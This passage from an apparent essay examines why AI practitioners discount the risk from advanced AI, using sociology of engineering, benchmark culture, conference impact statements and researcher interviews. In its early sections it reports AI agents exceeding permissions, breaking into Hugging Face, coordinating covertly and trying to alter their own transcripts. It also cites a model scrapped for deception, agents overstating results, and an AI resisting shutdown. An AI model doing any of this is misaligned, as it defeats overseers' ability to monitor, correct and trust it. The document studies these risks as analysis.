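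The AI Futures Project agrees that auditing and monitoring are valuable while AI is close to human level, because they give people time to develop something better. It doubts they would work on systems far more capable than their overseers. Similarly, a good password keeps out ordinary criminals, but an organisation facing a foreign intelligence service also has to make sure its own staff are loyal.

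An incident in 2026 gives each side some support. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes how roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, each supposed to work alone on a cybersecurity test, coordinated through a makeshift message board. The agents gained internet access without permission, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to alter the transcripts of their actions. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since paused training of its most capable models. Use therefore revealed a serious fault before it caused a catastrophe, and an institution responded, as the third and fourth premises predict.

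The attempt to alter the transcripts weakens the argument more, because people find faults by reading such records. If later systems succeed in altering them where these agents failed, operators could see fewer faults as the systems become more dangerous. Chan and colleagues add that recent generations of AI have become harder to oversee, and Kinniment and colleagues at METR report that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

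Narayanan and Kapoor discuss such dangers but call disaster from misaligned AI the most speculative risk they consider. By "speculative" they mean that the true risk may be zero and that further research could settle the matter. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements then resolved the uncertainty. The AI Futures Project responds with the example of COVID-19 in early March 2020, when some observers dismissed predictions of a pandemic as resting on unproven assumptions. The asteroid was visible years in advance, and measuring it did not make it more dangerous. Waiting for better evidence about AI is reasonable only if the evidence will arrive before the harm, which the third premise was supposed to establish.

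Correcting a fault also takes time after people have found it. Chan and colleagues expect attack and defence to keep pace with each other in purely digital fields such as cybersecurity, because AI can speed up both. Defence is harder in biology. AI might help design a virus and a vaccine equally quickly, but the virus spreads by itself, while people must manufacture, distribute and administer the vaccine.

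### Harm that accumulates

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that incremental AI development could lead to an existential catastrophe without a great leap in capability or an openly hostile machine. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. A firm that replaces some of its staff with cheaper AI makes a sensible decision, and its competitors will soon have to do the same. After enough such decisions, the economy and the state could run without most people's cooperation, and people would have lost much of their power to make either serve them.

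*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) breaks the economic risk into steps: AI becomes capable enough for widespread use, employers use it in place of people, and people without paid work cannot afford basic needs. The usual checks don't catch this because no product has to malfunction. The AI does the job its buyer wanted, so the buyer has no fault to report, unlike the grower who complains about the wrong diagnosis.

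*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios like this one for their shared assumption that AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose their power. For that to happen, chip factories, power stations and consumer markets would all have to keep working through what might be a severe social crisis. People would also still have votes in the early stages, and could use them to tax AI companies or limit what the companies automate.

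Kulveit and colleagues think people can still prevent the outcome, but only through a great deal of research, regulation and international coordination. They describe a mechanism but have no measurements of how far it has gone, so a practitioner could reasonably give the outcome a low probability. But a practitioner can't use the gradual pace of AI progress as a reason to dismiss it, because the mechanism depends on progress being gradual.

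### Engineering and philosophy

Part of this disagreement is about how to make predictions. In *More Is Different for AI*, a 2022 series of blog posts, the Berkeley statistician Jacob Steinhardt contrasted two approaches to AI safety. People who take the engineering approach start from existing systems. They work on problems that already matter, or on small ones that seem likely to grow, and they trust experiments. People who take the philosophy approach start by imagining extremely capable systems. They might ask what a machine would do if it pursued a single goal with superhuman skill, even though no such machine exists.

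Engineers working this way tend to miss qualitative changes. Steinhardt, who took his title from a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson, gave uranium as an example. A small amount does nothing special, but enough of it, packed densely enough, produces a nuclear reaction. Similarly, as language models grew, they became able to learn a new task from a few examples in the user's request, though nobody had trained them specifically to do that. An engineer who had studied only the smaller models would probably not have predicted this.

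The philosophers' thought experiments leave out how developers train and test a system, and those details may determine whether the imagined failure occurs. It is also hard to tell a sound thought experiment from a misleading one without running experiments. Steinhardt thought philosophers underrated how far findings about today's systems carry over to later ones.

Steinhardt started closer to the engineering approach but came to believe that most machine learning researchers give the philosophical approach too little credit. Machine learning had surprised people often enough that a careful engineer should expect more surprises. One of Steinhardt's posts explored a system that behaves well in training so that it can pursue different aims later. Four years after that, OpenAI scrapped a planned model because tests showed it was deceptive. Engineers had detected a kind of fault that philosophers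 described in advance, though not necessarily the strategy in Steinhardt's example.

The leaf engineer's job uses only the engineering approach, as does most work on benchmarks. This makes the incremental explanation more specific. Practitioners may think carefully about the future but still extrapolate from the systems they work on.

### When AI does the research

The argument from gradual progress is weakest for automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers and design their own successors. A company can put a new model to work on its own research as soon as training ends, so slow deployment offers little protection. As AI does more of the research, fewer people can notice faults, and institutions have less time to correct them.

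Chan and colleagues give the most detailed recent account of what might follow. Their co-authors include the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, all writing in a personal capacity. They describe a loop like Good's intelligence explosion, but with a workforce in place of a single machine.

The feedback loop begins when a company's models match its expert researchers at a similar running cost, because the company can then run many copies of the models. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate around ten trillion tokens, or short pieces of text, each day. A model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher a working day, so OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower, but even the low estimate far exceeds the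 thousands of people that frontier companies employ. The copies then find ways to make AI cheaper to run or better at research, which enlarges the workforce without new chips and helps it find the next improvement sooner.

Good ideas also get harder to find, and the loop speeds up only if the workforce grows fast enough to make up for this. In their simplified model, the growth rate of software quality, A, is:

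growth rate = c × A^(λ − β)

Here c is a constant, λ measures how much extra research labour adds to progress, and β measures how much harder improvements become as the software gets better. If λ is larger than β, each doubling of A takes less time than the one before.

Chan and colleagues average earlier estimates from three areas of AI research and get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With these values, each doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the last. If the first takes four and a half months, the next three take about 3.4, 2.6 and 2 months. After nine doublings, or roughly 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so what would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks.

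The pace in this calculation rises gradually, with each doubling taking about a quarter less time than the one before. That change can seem manageable from one doubling to the next, but a six-month safety review would span little more than one doubling at the beginning and about 13 once the pace is ten times as fast.

The estimates are shaky, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. For two of the three research areas, the plausible range includes values at which the loop slows down. If λ were 0.8 instead of 1.40, each doubling would take about 16 percent longer than the last. The historical data also come from years when companies were rapidly adding compute, so the estimates may attribute to software some gains that depended on more chips. Economists have tested models of this type on growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates considered here.

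Other limits could slow progress first. Experiments need compute, and a large training run can take three months or more. Tasks that AI cannot do may also hold up everything else. If they take a quarter of a research project's time, finishing the rest instantly makes the project only four times as fast. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the share of research tasks that AI can perform from the amount of research it produces per unit of compute on those tasks. In 80 percent of the paper's simulations, research per unit of compute had the lower returns, which makes it the likelier bottleneck.

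### Evidence from inside the companies

The companies report rapid automation of their research and development. At Anthropic, the share of this work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August, according to figures that Chan and colleagues cite.

OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, but their success rate varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

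Completing more tasks does not necessarily speed up research as a whole, so METR tried to measure the overall effect at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution probably accounted for most of the acceleration, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

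*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of original research that gave a different result. Staff at Epoch AI asked AI agents to invent a training method as good as a recent human one, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents' models had never seen the human method. The best attempt achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents overstated their findings in their write-ups.

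These findings are compatible, because OpenAI's researchers give their agents tasks that a person has already defined, while Epoch AI's agents had to come up with the idea themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) states that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and that overall progress will probably lag behind the company's measures of activity. If ideas and judgement remain human work, they could be the slow quarter of the project that limits its overall speed. Epoch AI compared the models with only one human method, though, and a model that falls well short of one good paper might do better against another. Much of the evidence also depends on what companies choose to disclose. *When AI Builds AI* (January 2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called such disclosures patchy and the existing evidence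 insufficient for forecasting automated research.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that faster progress could outpace people's ability to measure capabilities, assess risks and test safeguards. It also says there are reasons progress could slow.

In reply to the feedback argument, Narayanan and Kapoor say they expect AI's role in AI research to keep growing gradually, as it has for years. They deny that self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, arguing that better technical design cannot remove the external obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems. This is persuasive for medicine, where even a brilliant model's discoveries would still have to go through clinical trials. It is less persuasive for software research inside an AI company, where there is no regulator to wait for and the main obstacles are compute, training time and the tasks AI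 can't yet do. Nobody knows how long those obstacles will last. In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, but in a footnote to the AI as Normal Technology guide they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems do achieve it.

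## How professional training and publishing treat consequences

A practitioner may be calm about advanced AI because an argument like Narayanan and Kapoor's has persuaded them, or because nothing in their training or daily work gave them a reason to look for an argument. Sociologists have long studied why people in technical professions attend to some consequences of their work and overlook others. Their explanations differ on who should be calmest and what would change those people's minds, so evidence about practitioners can help decide between the explanations.

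### Habit, responsibility and puzzles

In a 1936 article, the American sociologist Robert Merton listed several reasons why people fail to foresee the effects of their actions. One is the "imperious immediacy of interest", in which a person wants the intended result so badly that they don't consider other effects. Another is habit. A method that worked before usually works again, so people stop checking whether it still suits the circumstances. An engineer who has shipped twelve versions of a leaf classifier, each a little better and none harmful, will expect the same of the thirteenth and will almost certainly be right. But it would be a mistake for the engineer to expect the same of a system that can do AI research.

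Deadlines and habit can both lead researchers to overlook consequences, but the two causes should produce different answers when somebody asks what those consequences are. A researcher absorbed in a deadline should be able to name side effects as soon as they stop and think, while one who relies on habit will sincerely report that, in their experience, nothing has gone wrong so far.

Merton returned to the subject in 1947, in an article about engineers whose machines put people out of work. He argued that engineers learn a sense of limited responsibility, in which they answer for whether the machine works and leave its effects on people to managers or society. Engineers who think this way may still foresee the consequences. An engineer could put the risk from advanced AI at 20 percent and keep training models, believing that the government should deal with the risk.

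*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers that 4,260 AI researchers gave in 2024. It found some evidence of this attitude, which it called a "division of moral labour", in which scientists do the research and society is responsible for its uses. Yet two thirds of the researchers agreed that the people who create AI systems should answer for the systems' effects. Merton's engineers would not have said this, although it is an easy statement to agree with.

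The historian of science Thomas Kuhn gave a different explanation in his 1962 book on scientific revolutions. He thought that most research is "normal science", in which people who share a framework spend their careers solving the puzzles it sets. These puzzles have an assured solution and rules for recognising one. He added that a framework can insulate researchers from socially important problems that they cannot state as puzzles. The question of success is one such problem. It has no dataset or scoring rule, so a researcher might think it important and still see no way to work on it.

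Kuhn's normal scientists solve their puzzles but leave the framework unexamined, whereas on the incremental view no problem is ever finished. Kuhn's account also predicts that researchers will take up a risk once someone has turned it into puzzles, and to some extent they have. In 2016 Dario Amodei, then at Google, and several colleagues turned the worry about badly specified objectives into a list of research problems, such as how to stop a cleaning robot from breaking things that its instructions don't mention. Ten years later OpenAI scrapped a planned model because of its results on tests for deception.

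### What engineering degrees do to concern

The sociologist Erin Cech looked for something like Merton's limited responsibility in engineering students. She surveyed more than 300 of them at four American institutions: a large state school, an elite technical school, a private liberal arts college and an engineering-only college (National Society of Professional Engineers, *Does Engineering School Lower Student Concern for Public Welfare?*, 2014). The students answered once a year for four years and again 18 months after graduation (EdTech Magazine, 2013). Following the same people over time is much better than comparing first-year students with graduates, who might have differed from the start.

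Cech tracked four kinds of concern, which IEEE Spectrum's *Engineering Education May Leave Students Apathetic About Social Issues* describes as a sense of ethical duty at work, an understanding of technology's consequences, an understanding of how people use machines, and social awareness. Concern for public welfare fell significantly during the degree. *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education*, a summary of the study, reports that it did not recover among graduates who took engineering jobs. Students also reported that their programmes treated ethical and social issues as less central than mathematics and science.

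Cech attributes the decline to three parts of engineering culture. Engineers try to keep politics out of their work, they separate "technical" from "social" tasks and value the social ones less, and they believe that success comes from individual talent, training and motivation. Cech suspects that a single ethics course can make the separation worse, because students see it as separate from real engineering. Cech suggests discussing ethics in the technical courses.

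The study leaves some doubt about how much of the decline engineering education caused, because it sampled only engineering students, and students of other subjects may also lose some of their idealism between 18 and 22. Students' concern was related to how much their programmes emphasised social issues, which suggests that teaching matters. But students' beliefs differed little across the four institutions, even though the institutions placed different emphasis on these issues. According to the summary, this is because unconventional programmes still need accreditation, which pushes them to resemble the rest.

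If Cech's findings applied to AI, people with an engineering education would be less interested in all of its social consequences, from biased hiring software to extinction. The findings do not explain why a researcher would campaign against biased software but dismiss the risk of extinction. Cech measured how much students cared about public welfare, and people can care less about a danger without thinking it less likely. The study also does not cover the many machine learning researchers who come from mathematics or physics.

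### Salary and self-image

People tend to reach the conclusions they want, but only when they can find a justification that seems reasonable to them. The psychologist Ziva Kunda made this case in a 1990 review of experiments on motivated reasoning. People usually search their memories and the evidence selectively, and stop when they have enough to support the conclusion they want.

Practitioners have at least two motives for wanting AI to be safe. Some have a financial motive because their salary or shares depend on the work going ahead. The other motive is self-image. A professor who has spent thirty years on neural networks may earn nothing extra from the AI boom and still hate the thought that the work was a mistake. Russell's charge of tribalism is a version of the self-image explanation.

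Motivated reasoning could also make the incremental view a result of a researcher's calm about risk instead of its cause. Someone who already wants to be calm needs a respectable reason, and can truthfully say, "I've worked on this for years and it improves a point at a time." Studying researchers who retire or leave a company could help tell these explanations apart. If salary was behind their calm, their concern should rise even though their technical experience hasn't changed.

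O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more likely than those elsewhere to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. This fits the salary explanation, but people who worry less about AI may also be more willing to join firms. People can also have financial reasons not to play down advanced AI. A company trying to raise billions of dollars benefits if investors believe that its models will soon match people, and a safety researcher is paid to study a danger. Staff of firms were also more likely than university researchers to name hype as their main worry (7 percent against 4), which would be surprising if they mostly believed whatever raises the share price.

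Evidence of a motive doesn't show that a conclusion is false. A tobacco company's chemist can be right about the melting point of nicotine. If the salary explanation is correct, it is a reason to give practitioners' reassurances less weight as testimony and to examine their arguments more closely.

### The certainty trough

The explanations so far all suggest why builders might be too calm. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie's theory predicts the opposite. In *The Certainty Trough* (1998), he argues that several pieces of research suggest a more complicated pattern than the natural expectation that people closest to a technology trust it most and people who know nothing about it fear it.

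The best-known case comes from MacKenzie's own history of nuclear missile guidance. The specialists who produced the accuracy figures knew how they had done so and had doubts. People who were committed to the missile programme and only used the figures were more confident. Opponents of the programme and supporters of rival technologies had the most doubts. Barry Goldwater, who wanted more spending on bombers, made the missiles' doubtful accuracy an issue in his 1964 presidential campaign. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the technology, the line is fairly high for the builders, dips into the trough for the committed users, and is highest for the outsiders.

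For AI, the builders would be the people who train the models. The committed users might be executives, investors and engineers who build products on models that others trained. MacKenzie's theory predicts that a sales director at an AI company should be surer of the technology than someone who trains its models and sees training runs fail. The incremental explanation predicts nearly the reverse, since the person training the models has the most experience of small, harmless improvements.

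The theory is about uncertainty rather than worry. A builder may doubt that a model will stay under control, or doubt that it will ever be capable enough for control to matter. Karpathy's years of working toward each extra nine of reliability gave him the second kind of doubt. Still, putting the risk of catastrophe at one in a million is a very confident claim, and builders who are unsure what their systems will become should find it hard to justify. So if the trough exists in AI, builders should be reluctant to rule anything out, and complacency should be more common among people one step removed from the building.

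O'Donovan and colleagues think their survey supports MacKenzie, though they compared researchers mainly with the public and not with committed users. One objection to the theory is that MacKenzie's certainty trough (the name used in a reading group's 2007 blog post, *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"*) places people on a single line by distance, when they also differ in other ways. Goldwater's doubts had a lot to do with his politics. Similarly, an academic who favours a rival approach to AI and an illustrator who has lost work to image generators are both outsiders, but they have different reasons for doubt.

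The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen raised a more damaging objection after interviewing and observing climate modellers. She found that producers and users were hard to tell apart, because people at several sites contribute to the same climate model, and that modellers were sometimes worse than some users at spotting their models' shortcomings. Both findings apply to AI. Hundreds of people work on a frontier model, and someone who prepares its training data may know little more than a customer about how it behaves. The leaf engineer builds a classifier but uses neural networks that other people designed. And if builders can become too attached to a model to notice its faults, working closely with the technology does not guarantee that they will doubt it.

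### Benchmarks as a reward system

Academic researchers need publications to get jobs and grants, so what journals and conferences reward affects what they work on. Machine learning journals and conferences have often rewarded the best benchmark scores.

Benchmarks appeared in the late 1950s, nearly vanished in the 1970s and spread in the late 1980s, according to *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from a Max Planck institute. Statisticians advised keeping test data locked away, but machine learning researchers put it online for everyone to use. The account calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" because they worked even though, by the usual rules, they should not have. In the 2010s, ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs, was central to the rise of deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers.

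Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, used interviews and computational analyses to trace how benchmarking prepared the way for deep learning. They argue that this produced an "epistemic monoculture", a field in which almost everyone pursues knowledge in the same way. A related article, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, contrasts AI with fields where researchers reach agreement slowly through peer review and citation and weigh several qualities at once; a benchmark replaces much of that process with one number.

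Suppose a doctoral student has a year to produce a paper. A new approach might have a one-in-ten chance of beating the best published score, while adding a component to the current best method might have a seven-in-ten chance. Reviewers can check a score in a minute, but defending a new idea with a mediocre score takes a long argument. The student can see that adding a component is safer without having any opinion about the future of AI. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems in AI evaluation, quotes Koch and Peterson's conclusion that the safest choice becomes "incrementally advancing proven methods, not innovating new ones".

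*Position* (2024), a paper arguing that machine learning should publish more negative results, says that researchers rely too much on predictive performance when they judge a new method. If a promising idea brings no reliable gain, its inventor often has nothing to publish, and another student may waste a year on the same idea. Orr and Kang (2024), in *AI as a Sport*, add that benchmark makers often build datasets in arbitrary ways that capture little of the ability a benchmark is supposed to measure, so the scores students compete for may not mean much.

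Professional incentives are a simple cause for the first two of the incremental explanation's four claims. Practitioners seldom write about the question of success because nobody rewards them for it, and they see their work as small steps because they get published for small steps. The third claim, that this lowers their estimate of the risk, doesn't follow. A tax lawyer also spends the day on small technical problems, and can hold any view about whether the tax system is fair.

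Benchmark competition may even draw attention to advanced AI. People who see scores rise year after year are inclined to extrapolate, and those who follow the scores closely may be the first to see where the trend is heading.

The competition also led thousands of researchers, each making a safe career choice, to put most of the field's effort into deep learning, and progress was fast. Several other approaches to machine learning faded after about 2014. According to the 2025 review, Koch and Peterson partly blame benchmarks, which suit deep learning because its scores rise reliably with scale. Koch is concerned with present problems, such as copyright violations, harm to underpaid data workers and energy use. But if deep learning leads to advanced AI, the same reward system will have helped to produce it without anyone having to decide that it was a good idea.

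### What highly cited papers mention

For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2021), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues took the 100 most highly cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two of the field's most prestigious conferences, for 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion sentence by sentence, and noted every quality presented as desirable.

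The team started with a list of ethical principles and user rights from earlier work, so that it would notice them if they appeared. It added other values as it read, first in a trial set of ten papers and then in the rest, and found 59 values in more than 3,500 annotated sentences. Two people independently annotated 40 percent of the papers. They agreed 87 percent of the time on whether a sentence expressed a value, but their agreement on the values in a whole paper was only moderate by the usual statistical measure. They agreed more closely on whether a paper discussed negative effects.

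| Value | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Performance | 96% |
| Generalisation to new cases | 89% |
| Building on past work | 88% |
| Quantitative evidence | 85% |
| Efficiency | 84% |
| Novelty | 77% |

Performance includes accuracy, so the leaf engineer's main concern was close to universal. None of the 100 papers mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Sixty-eight did not mention any need in society, and only four made a rigorous case that the research would meet one. Ninety-eight did not mention any possible negative effect, one mentioned the possibility, and one discussed it.

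The results support the claim that practitioners present their work as incremental, since 88 percent of the papers treated building on earlier work as a merit. They also give some evidence against the salary explanation. The share of papers with a company author rose from 24 percent in 2008 and 2009 to 55 percent ten years later. But only two papers in the whole sample mentioned harm, so almost none did even when three quarters of the papers had no company author.

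Birhane and colleagues chose highly cited papers because they influence other papers, but they are not typical. Studying more papers requires automated reading. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) takes this approach to trace values over time, and proposes extending it to introductions and full papers. Abstracts have even less room than introductions to discuss consequences. Birhane and colleagues had also tried automatic labelling on their own sample, and found that it missed new values and favoured ones that were easy to identify.

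The researchers who wrote the 98 papers that don't mention harm may still have thought about it. Authors write conference papers to win over reviewers from the same community, and they have limited space, so Birhane and colleagues treat the papers as evidence of what authors believe the community values. An author who left out a paragraph on misuse may never have thought of misuse, or may have considered it at length and decided that a reviewer would prefer another experiment. Finding out which would require asking authors for the paragraph and seeing what they write.

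### What authors wrote when a conference asked

In 2020, NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its "broader impact", covering ethical aspects and future consequences for society, good and bad. The statement did not count toward the page limit. The organisers said they would not reject a paper for its statement alone, but reviewers could flag ethical concerns. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) reports that 13 technically strong papers went to ethics advisers. The conference rejected four of them and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the statement or removed a problematic dataset.

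Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. Only 185 papers, about 10 percent, effectively opted out, for example by writing "Not applicable". About 80 percent of the statements contained some synonym of "negative". Counting synonyms is crude, and Birhane and colleagues studied earlier papers that were much more widely cited. Even so, the gap between 80 percent and their 2 percent is too large for the choice of papers alone to explain. Most authors could say something about harm when the conference gave them a place to discuss it.

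The impact statements were short, with a median length of 138 words. In a separate survey of about 50 researchers, which Ashurst and colleagues cite, the vast majority had spent less than two hours on their statements, and just under half had spent less than one. On average, a statement used 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative". Ashurst and colleagues partly blame the requirement, which came with little guidance and no standard of quality. Some authors may also have confused the statements with the impact sections of grant applications, which are meant to advertise benefits.

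Opt-out rates were highest in theory (25 percent) and optimisation (24 percent), where papers are often about proofs, and were 2 percent in applications. This only partly fits the incremental explanation. If competing for accuracy keeps people from thinking about consequences, researchers who work on benchmarks should have opted out most. However, the conference had told theorists that they could opt out, which may account for much of the gap. Within applications, statements about computer vision, a field shaped by benchmarks such as ImageNet, averaged 166 words, against 265 for health. That difference fits the explanation better, though researchers in health may simply find it easier to picture whom their work could hurt.

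*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) shows in more detail which consequences authors had in mind. The researchers read statements in random order and grouped what they found into themes, stopping at 300 statements because new ones added little. A statement could fall under several themes.

| Theme | Share of 300 statements |
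|---|---|
| Efficiency | 30% |
| Bias and fairness | 24% |
| Robustness and reliability | 21% |
| Privacy | 19% |
| Generalisability | 15% |
| Accuracy | 13% |
| Interpretability | 10% |
| Environment | 10% |
| Labour | 6% |
| Media, including fake news | 6% |
| Wider access to technology | 6% |

Several of these are technical values from Birhane and colleagues' list that authors now presented as benefits to society. Losing control of advanced AI is not among the themes, though a few statements could have mentioned it without it becoming one. Only about 10 percent of the statements mentioned when effects might appear, and these rarely did more than distinguish immediate effects from later ones.

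In one statement, researchers described their method as "an improvement of existing capabilities" that introduced no radically new ones, and concluded that it was unlikely to make misuse easier. This reasoning comes very close to the incremental explanation. Nanayakkara and colleagues found similar reasoning in other statements but did not count how often it appeared.

This reasoning is often correct about a single paper, but it fails when everyone in a field applies it to their own paper and nobody adds up the results. Suppose researchers publish 500 papers on a problem, and each removes 1 percent of the remaining errors. Every author can truthfully write that their paper changed very little, yet together the papers cut errors to 0.7 percent of the original number, a factor of about 150. By the step formula, if a system started with an error rate of 10 percent per step, the number of steps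 it could complete half the time would rise from about 7 to about 1,050.

The conference asked each author about the consequences of "their work", so an author could answer truthfully about one paper without considering what the field is trying to build. The statements are therefore good evidence of whether researchers can think of harms from a particular method, but poor evidence of whether they have considered what would happen if the field succeeded.

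In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist on which authors reported whether they had discussed any potential negative effects on society. They could put the discussion anywhere in the paper, but it now counted toward the page limit. Authors got an extra page to make up for this, though Ashurst and colleagues point out that they could use it for something else. NeurIPS was still using a checklist in 2025. ICML required an impact statement in 2024 and 2025, but offered authors a ready-made one for ordinary cases, which reads in part that the work has many potential consequences for society, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". An author can paste that in without thinking about any consequences, so its presence in a paper isn't evidence that the author considered them.

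Even a long and careful statement can leave out what some of its authors worry about most. The longest statement in 2020, at 4,337 words, was in the paper that introduced GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. The paper won one of the conference's best paper awards, and some of its authors had worked mainly on the ethical analysis. The statement covered misuse, fairness and energy use in detail but left out the safety of advanced AI. Two of its authors, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, left OpenAI soon afterwards and helped found Anthropic, largely because of their concern about that subject. Amodei had published his list of problems with badly specified objectives four years before the GPT-3 paper.

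## What researchers say in interviews

Interviewers can ask researchers about subjects their papers leave out and press them on vague answers. In February and March 2022, about nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Vael Gates of Stanford interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of their field. According to the project page, *Interviews*, Gates picked 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021 and found the other five through recommendations. Their answers are now best read as a historical record of what ordinary conference authors thought before most of the public had used a chatbot.

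### First reactions in 2022

Gates (2022) described the method and early results in a talk that June. Each conversation lasted 40 to 60 minutes and began with open questions about the benefits and risks of AI and about the world in 50 years. Gates then asked when AI would be able to do any human job, including a chief executive's, and presented two arguments that such AI would be dangerous. The emailed invitation did not mention AI safety, so people shouldn't have accepted because of an interest in it. But Gates recalled a response rate below 5 percent, even with payment, and thought this favoured friendly people who had time to talk.

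Most participants had not thought about AI 50 years ahead. While 76 percent had heard of AI safety, only 41 percent had heard of AI alignment, and Gates noted that people who recognised the term could not always define it. Researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind did know the term. One reader of Gates's *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (2022), a set of 11 conversations, got the impression that many AI researchers knew the arguments well. Gates replied that this was true of the five researchers chosen individually, who had thought about alignment more than most, but not of most conference authors.

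Three quarters of the participants said at some point that AI able to do any human job would arrive eventually. Of these, 32 percent expected it within 50 years and 40 percent in 50 to 200 years. Among the 22 percent who thought it would never arrive, the most common reason was that they could not see how current progress would lead to it. They were extrapolating from the systems they worked on, as Steinhardt's engineers do. Some participants seem to have formed their opinions on the spot. Thirty said at some point that such AI would never exist, and nine of them also gave a date for it in the same conversation.

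Gates introduced the alignment problem with the example of an AI chief executive told to maximise profit without exploiting anyone. He asked whether highly intelligent systems would fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and whether this would be dangerous. Of the 95 people who responded, 55 called the argument valid at some point and 58 called it invalid at some point, so at least 18 did both. Gates then asked whether such a system would try to avoid being switched off, because it could not achieve its goal once it was off. Fifty-five of 91 people called that argument valid.

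The objections to the alignment argument included that:

- developers would solve the problem in the normal course of their work
- testing would catch faults before release
- nobody would give an AI such a badly designed objective
- people have conflicting aims too
- alignment doesn't have to be perfect.

The first two resemble the argument from gradual progress. People who had hardly considered the question of success could therefore give a reason not to worry within minutes of hearing it. Gates often responded with counterarguments, such as that an AI able to reason well might foresee an attempt to shut it down. Another 17 participants worried more about people misusing AI, and 11 thought that other threats to humanity were worse. Russia invaded Ukraine while the interviews were under way.

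If incremental work leads researchers to underweight risk, those whose work resembles the leaf classifier should be the least worried. The leaf engineer works in computer vision, where 57 percent of researchers never accepted the alignment argument, compared with 18 percent of people working on privacy, robustness and other aspects of safety. Vision researchers were also the least likely to have heard of AI safety. But 56 percent of theorists, who mostly prove theorems instead of competing on benchmarks, didn't accept the argument either. Each of these groups had about 20 members or fewer, so a few different answers could have changed their order.

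Some of the researchers' calm does seem to have come from not having thought about the risk. Thirty participants had never heard of AI alignment but called the argument for it valid once Gates explained it. However, it is easy to agree with a friendly interviewer, especially one who is very worried about the risk, as Gates was. The count is also generous, because accepting the argument at any point in the conversation counted as calling it valid.

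Five or six months later, Gates asked participants whether the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 42 of the 82 who replied said yes. Twelve had done something new in their work as a result. The question did not cover which way their beliefs had moved, and people who had not accepted the alignment argument were more likely to report a lasting effect than those who had.

Gates also asked some participants whether they would work on alignment. Most were not interested in switching fields. Their reasons included that the problem was not theirs to address and that they would need to see examples of it in current systems.

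### Why computer scientists put off thinking about consequences

*That's important, but* (Do, Pang and colleagues, 2023) is a study of how researchers deal with consequences that are more clearly theirs to address. The team interviewed 20 computer scientists at ten North American universities about the unintended effects of their own research. Half were professors and half were doctoral students or postdocs. Nine worked mainly in AI, and all 20 did applied research that had led, or could lead, to systems for the public. Although the interviews were not about advanced AI, they help explain how people can accept that a question is important and still not ask it.

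All 20 interviewees said that researchers should consider unintended consequences throughout a project, but none did so on their own initiative. They did so when a form required it, such as a grant application or a conference's ethics statement. Ten said they didn't spend enough time on it, and four said they spent none. The unanimous answer is weak evidence of concern, since few people would tell an interviewer that they don't care how their work affects others. Their admissions of neglect are more believable because they are less flattering.

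Eighteen of the 20 researchers recalled at least one unintended consequence of their work. This counts against habit as the cause, which Merton suggested it can be, because researchers misled by habit should have reported that nothing had gone wrong so far. One had released a prototype expecting hardly anyone to try it, then spent nights repairing it after the public sent it more than a million inputs designed to make it fail. Another changed research topics after reading Reddit comments about a video of the project. The count by Do and colleagues includes welcome surprises, but 13 participants said such experiences had affected their later research decisions.

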